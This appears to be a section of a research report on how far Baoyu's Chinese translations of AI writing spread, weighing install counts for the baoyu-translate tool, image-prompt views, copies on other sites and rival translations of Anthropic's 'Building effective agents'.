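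Transcription errors can easily end up in the translation. An unsigned document, *提升 ChatGPT 翻译质量的简单 prompt*, applies a two-round prompt like Baoyu's to the subtitles of an AI talk. In its sample transcript, the speaker praises insights based on "church principles", almost certainly a mishearing of "first principles". The prompt forbids adding or omitting anything, so a model following it strictly could translate "church" literally. A model with more freedom to rewrite might correct the mistake or invent a meaning for it.

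Subtitles are difficult to divide and time because Chinese word order differs from English. Speech-recognition software often breaks a sentence into several timed fragments, and a natural Chinese version may need to start with the last one. Translating each fragment separately keeps the timing but produces broken sentences. Translating the whole sentence at once produces Chinese that reads better, but someone then has to divide it among the original time slots.

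Baoyu's March 2024 prompt includes an instruction to keep "the format of the transcript unchanged", which suggests Baoyu was using the method, or an earlier form of it, on transcripts. The instruction may have helped keep time codes in place.

Baoyu was building a subtitle editor for checking subtitles, with the video player and the subtitle text in separate modules. As an example of a new feature, Baoyu described highlighting the current subtitle and scrolling the text as the video plays, which would let an editor compare each line with the speech. Baoyu was answering a reader about designing software in independent parts, so there was no particular reason to explain how the app handled translation or timing.

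## Which translations spread most widely among Chinese readers?

There isn't enough public data to rank the translations. Searches turned up no count of views, reads, reposts or plays for any of Baoyu's translations or subtitled videos. The best-documented case of spread is the February 2026 digest of Lex Fridman's podcast. Someone copied the digest into a Chinese AI knowledge base on the day it came out. The large numbers associated with Baoyu are for image prompts and the translation tool, so they are weak evidence of how many people read the translations.

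### The available figures

| Item | Figure | Date | What it measures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Baoyu's image prompts | Several million | December 2025 | Total views on X, according to Baoyu |
| baoyu-translate | About 3,000 | About 11 March 2026 | Installs in its first five days |
| baoyu-translate, second registry | 980 and 34 | April 2026 | Probably downloads and installs |
| baoyu-translate | 18,905 | Mid-June 2026 | Installs to date |
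| baoyu-translate | About 25,600 | Late August to early November 2026 | Installs to date |
| Taiwanese version of baoyu-translate | 8 | Late June 2026 or after | Installs |
| Another person's translation of an Anthropic essay | 7 | June 2026 | Reads on Juejin, a Chinese site for programmers |

Only the last row is for a translation, and it isn't one of Baoyu's.

The apps themselves have better figures. X shows a view count under each post, and WeChat shows how many times people have opened an article, up to "100,000+". The two measures aren't comparable, because a view on X only means that the post appeared on a screen. Someone who collected both could rank Baoyu's X posts and WeChat articles separately, but not together. The listing pages on baoyu.io don't show any counts.

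### Copies of Baoyu's work

WaytoAGI is a Chinese knowledge base about AI, hosted on the workplace software Feishu. Its copy of the Fridman digest credits 宝玉 and links to the WeChat original, published at 13:53 on 1 February 2026. The user who posted the copy last edited it the same day. The copy's title starts with a label meaning "column: conversations and interviews". If WaytoAGI added that label, the site probably collects pieces like this regularly, so the copy may reflect routine filing more than special enthusiasm for this one.

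The copy made the digest available to people who don't follow Baoyu on WeChat. It has no read count, so the number of extra readers is unknown.

Some of the interest must also have come from the podcast itself. The Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for State of AI in 2026* is a free, human-made English transcript with chapters and timestamps. Anyone with a language model could turn it into a Chinese summary. Baoyu's version came out quickly, was somewhat selective and had a title aimed at Chinese readers. The podcast's title lists China fourth, after language models, coding and scaling laws, while Baoyu's puts competition between China and the US first. The conversation also starts with that competition, so Baoyu may have been following its order.

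The other copies are of Baoyu's own posts. One site hosted on GitHub reproduces the post about getting GPT to translate long articles, including the full prompt, and adds a summary with sections for key points and risks. Another blog reproduces an earlier version of the prompt and calls its author "Teacher Baoyu" (宝玉老师), a common respectful form of address.

The searches found no copy of a full translation, and no newspaper article or course that cites one by name. People may still have shared or used the translations. Search engines cover WeChat and Weibo poorly, and a Chinese writer who learned about an essay from Baoyu's translation would normally cite the English author. The searches were more likely to find copied prompts, because programmers have a practical reason to save prompts on their own blogs, where search engines can find them.

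My best guess is that digests of well-known interviews spread furthest, because they are short and cover people readers have already heard of. I have only one documented copy to support this, which is weak evidence.

### An essay's readers and a translation's readers

Anthropic's *Building effective agents* shows why the popularity of an English text can't be used to measure the popularity of Baoyu's translation. Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang published the essay on 19 December 2024. It advises developers to build with simple patterns they can combine and to avoid complicated frameworks. Willison, in a piece also titled *Building effective agents*, called the essay "outstanding" and praised its clear and consistently used definition of "agent".

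Chinese developers had many ways to read it. At least four people or sites published translations with the English alongside:

- *构建高质量Agent【Building effective agents】*, on the programmers' site CSDN, opens by saying that the copyright belongs to Anthropic.
- *Anthropic经典文章：构建高效智能体*, on Juejin, is the translation with seven reads.
- zzekelan's *Building effective agents* is on a personal site with a section for translations.
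- *如何构建有效的代理* is on another personal blog.

Volcengine's *构建高效 AI Agent*, an explainer on the developer site of ByteDance's cloud business, describes the essay as newly published and quotes a passage in English, so it was probably based on the original. People were still producing new versions of the material more than a year later. In April 2026, hchen13 posted *Building Effective Agents 演讲转写中英对照*, a bilingual transcript of a related talk by a speaker identified as Barry.

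A search found no Baoyu translation of the essay, though one may well exist, since the essay came out three weeks before the earliest January 2025 entry counted in this report. The essay was clearly available to Chinese readers without Baoyu, and so was Anthropic's account of its multi-agent research system, which also has several Chinese translations by other people.

A translation of a famous essay can still attract few readers, as the seven reads on Juejin show. That count shouldn't be taken as typical, though. The translator calls the essay a "classic", which suggests the post was written long after 2024, by which time most interested developers had probably read the essay elsewhere. The count may also date from soon after the post went up.

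Baoyu's main advantages over these translators are probably an existing audience and a regular supply of new pieces. Baoyu often translates quickly too, but so do some of the others. The CSDN version is dated 20 December 2024, one day after the essay, although the translator may have copied that date from Anthropic's page.

It is sometimes possible to work out which translation a Chinese writer used. The word for "agent" isn't enough, because Baoyu, zzekelan and the Juejin translator all use 智能体. Whole phrases are more distinctive. The essay's second sentence begins with "Consistently", and the four translations each handle it differently:

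| Translation | Chinese for "Consistently" | Literal meaning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CSDN | 一直以来 | All along |
| Juejin | 反复观察到一个规律 | Repeatedly observed a pattern |
| zzekelan | 我们一再留意到 | We noticed again and again |
| 如何构建有效的代理 | 始终如一的是 | What is always the same is |

Baoyu's translations have distinctive wording, such as the mistaken title of Amodei's essay, "machines loved by benevolence", and the whiteboard that Baoyu added to Anthropic's article on MCP. Searching WeChat and Weibo for these phrases would be an easy way to look for uncredited copies and quotations. A quotation that contains one of them, with similar wording around it, probably came from Baoyu's version.

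### Image prompts

On 11 December 2025, Baoyu wrote that posts with prompts for Nano Banana Pro, Google's image generator, had several million views on X in total. Baoyu had made several hundred images by then and said AI had written most of the prompts.

Several million views across several hundred images average very roughly 10,000 per image. This is an imprecise measure of the account's reach because Baoyu may not have posted every image, and a few popular posts could account for most of the views.

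The prompts also spread beyond X. *AI 生图精品提示词*, a selection of image prompts on Frytea's blog, includes one for a miniature shop shaped like a brand's best-known product and links to Baoyu's X post, whose ID corresponds to 30 November 2025.

These views are a poor measure of interest in the translations. People can enjoy a picture without reading Chinese, and the shop prompt is in English, so some of the audience may not have been Chinese readers. Reading a long translation also takes much more effort than looking at an image.

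### Users of the translation prompts

Baoyu's methods have spread separately from the translations. Baoyu mentions user complaints in *GPT 无法翻译超长内容的提示词优化尝试*, which confirms that other people were using the custom ChatGPT, but doesn't say how many.

LonelyTrek openly adapted Baoyu's translation workflow and reports a visible improvement in quality. Long Twitter posts and YouTube videos that LonelyTrek once found difficult now read smoothly. The main drawback is the workflow's heavy token use. This is one person's impression, but it shows how Baoyu can influence what people read without translating it.

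pyvideotrans, an open-source program for translating and dubbing videos, published a one-sentence prompt that closely matches Baoyu's from January 2025. The similarity alone doesn't establish who borrowed from whom, or whether they had a common source.

### Installs of baoyu-translate

The tool has the most detailed figures, but they are easy to misread. The skills.sh directory showed 3,000 weekly installs when the tool was five days old, so that was also its total at that point. VibeIndex later showed 18,905 installs, and Claude Marketplaces showed 25,600. Those two directories give users the skills.sh installation command, so they probably repeat its count. If so, installs slowed from about 600 a day in the first five days to about 165 a day through mid-June, and then to 100 a day at most.

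baoyu-translate probably had a fast start because an audience already existed. The tool belongs to a bundle that Baoyu publishes on the code-hosting site GitHub, and the bundle already had 8,200 stars (GitHub's version of bookmarks) when the translation tool was five days old. The bundle had 27,000 stars by the time of the latest install count. Those stars are for the whole bundle, which also includes tools for making comics and slides.

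The install count doesn't measure the number of users, either. Of the first 3,000 installs, skills.sh attributed about 2,900 to each of six agent programs, including Codex and GitHub Copilot. Very few people use all six, so the installer probably puts one copy in a shared folder and counts it for every program that can read the folder.

Many people also seem to install the whole bundle without choosing individual tools. The latest count for baoyu-translate is 25,600 installs, almost the same as the 25,700 for Release Skills. Judging by its name, Release Skills helps developers publish new versions of Skills, which few people looking for a translator would need. So a large share of baoyu-translate's installs may have come from people who wanted something else in the bundle and never translated anything with it.

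Of the 24 tools in the bundle, baoyu-translate ranks 17th by installs. The most popular, with 34,500 installs, posts articles to WeChat. That suggests a fair number of users publish in Chinese, and some may be using baoyu-translate to produce translations under their own names.

Other registries show much smaller numbers. In April 2026, ClawHub listed two figures for baoyu-translate without clear labels: 980, which is probably downloads, and 34, probably installs. Another developer adapted the bundle into Traditional Chinese for Taiwan, and that version's translation tool had eight installs. All of these figures are consistent with either a few hundred or a few thousand people regularly using baoyu-translate.
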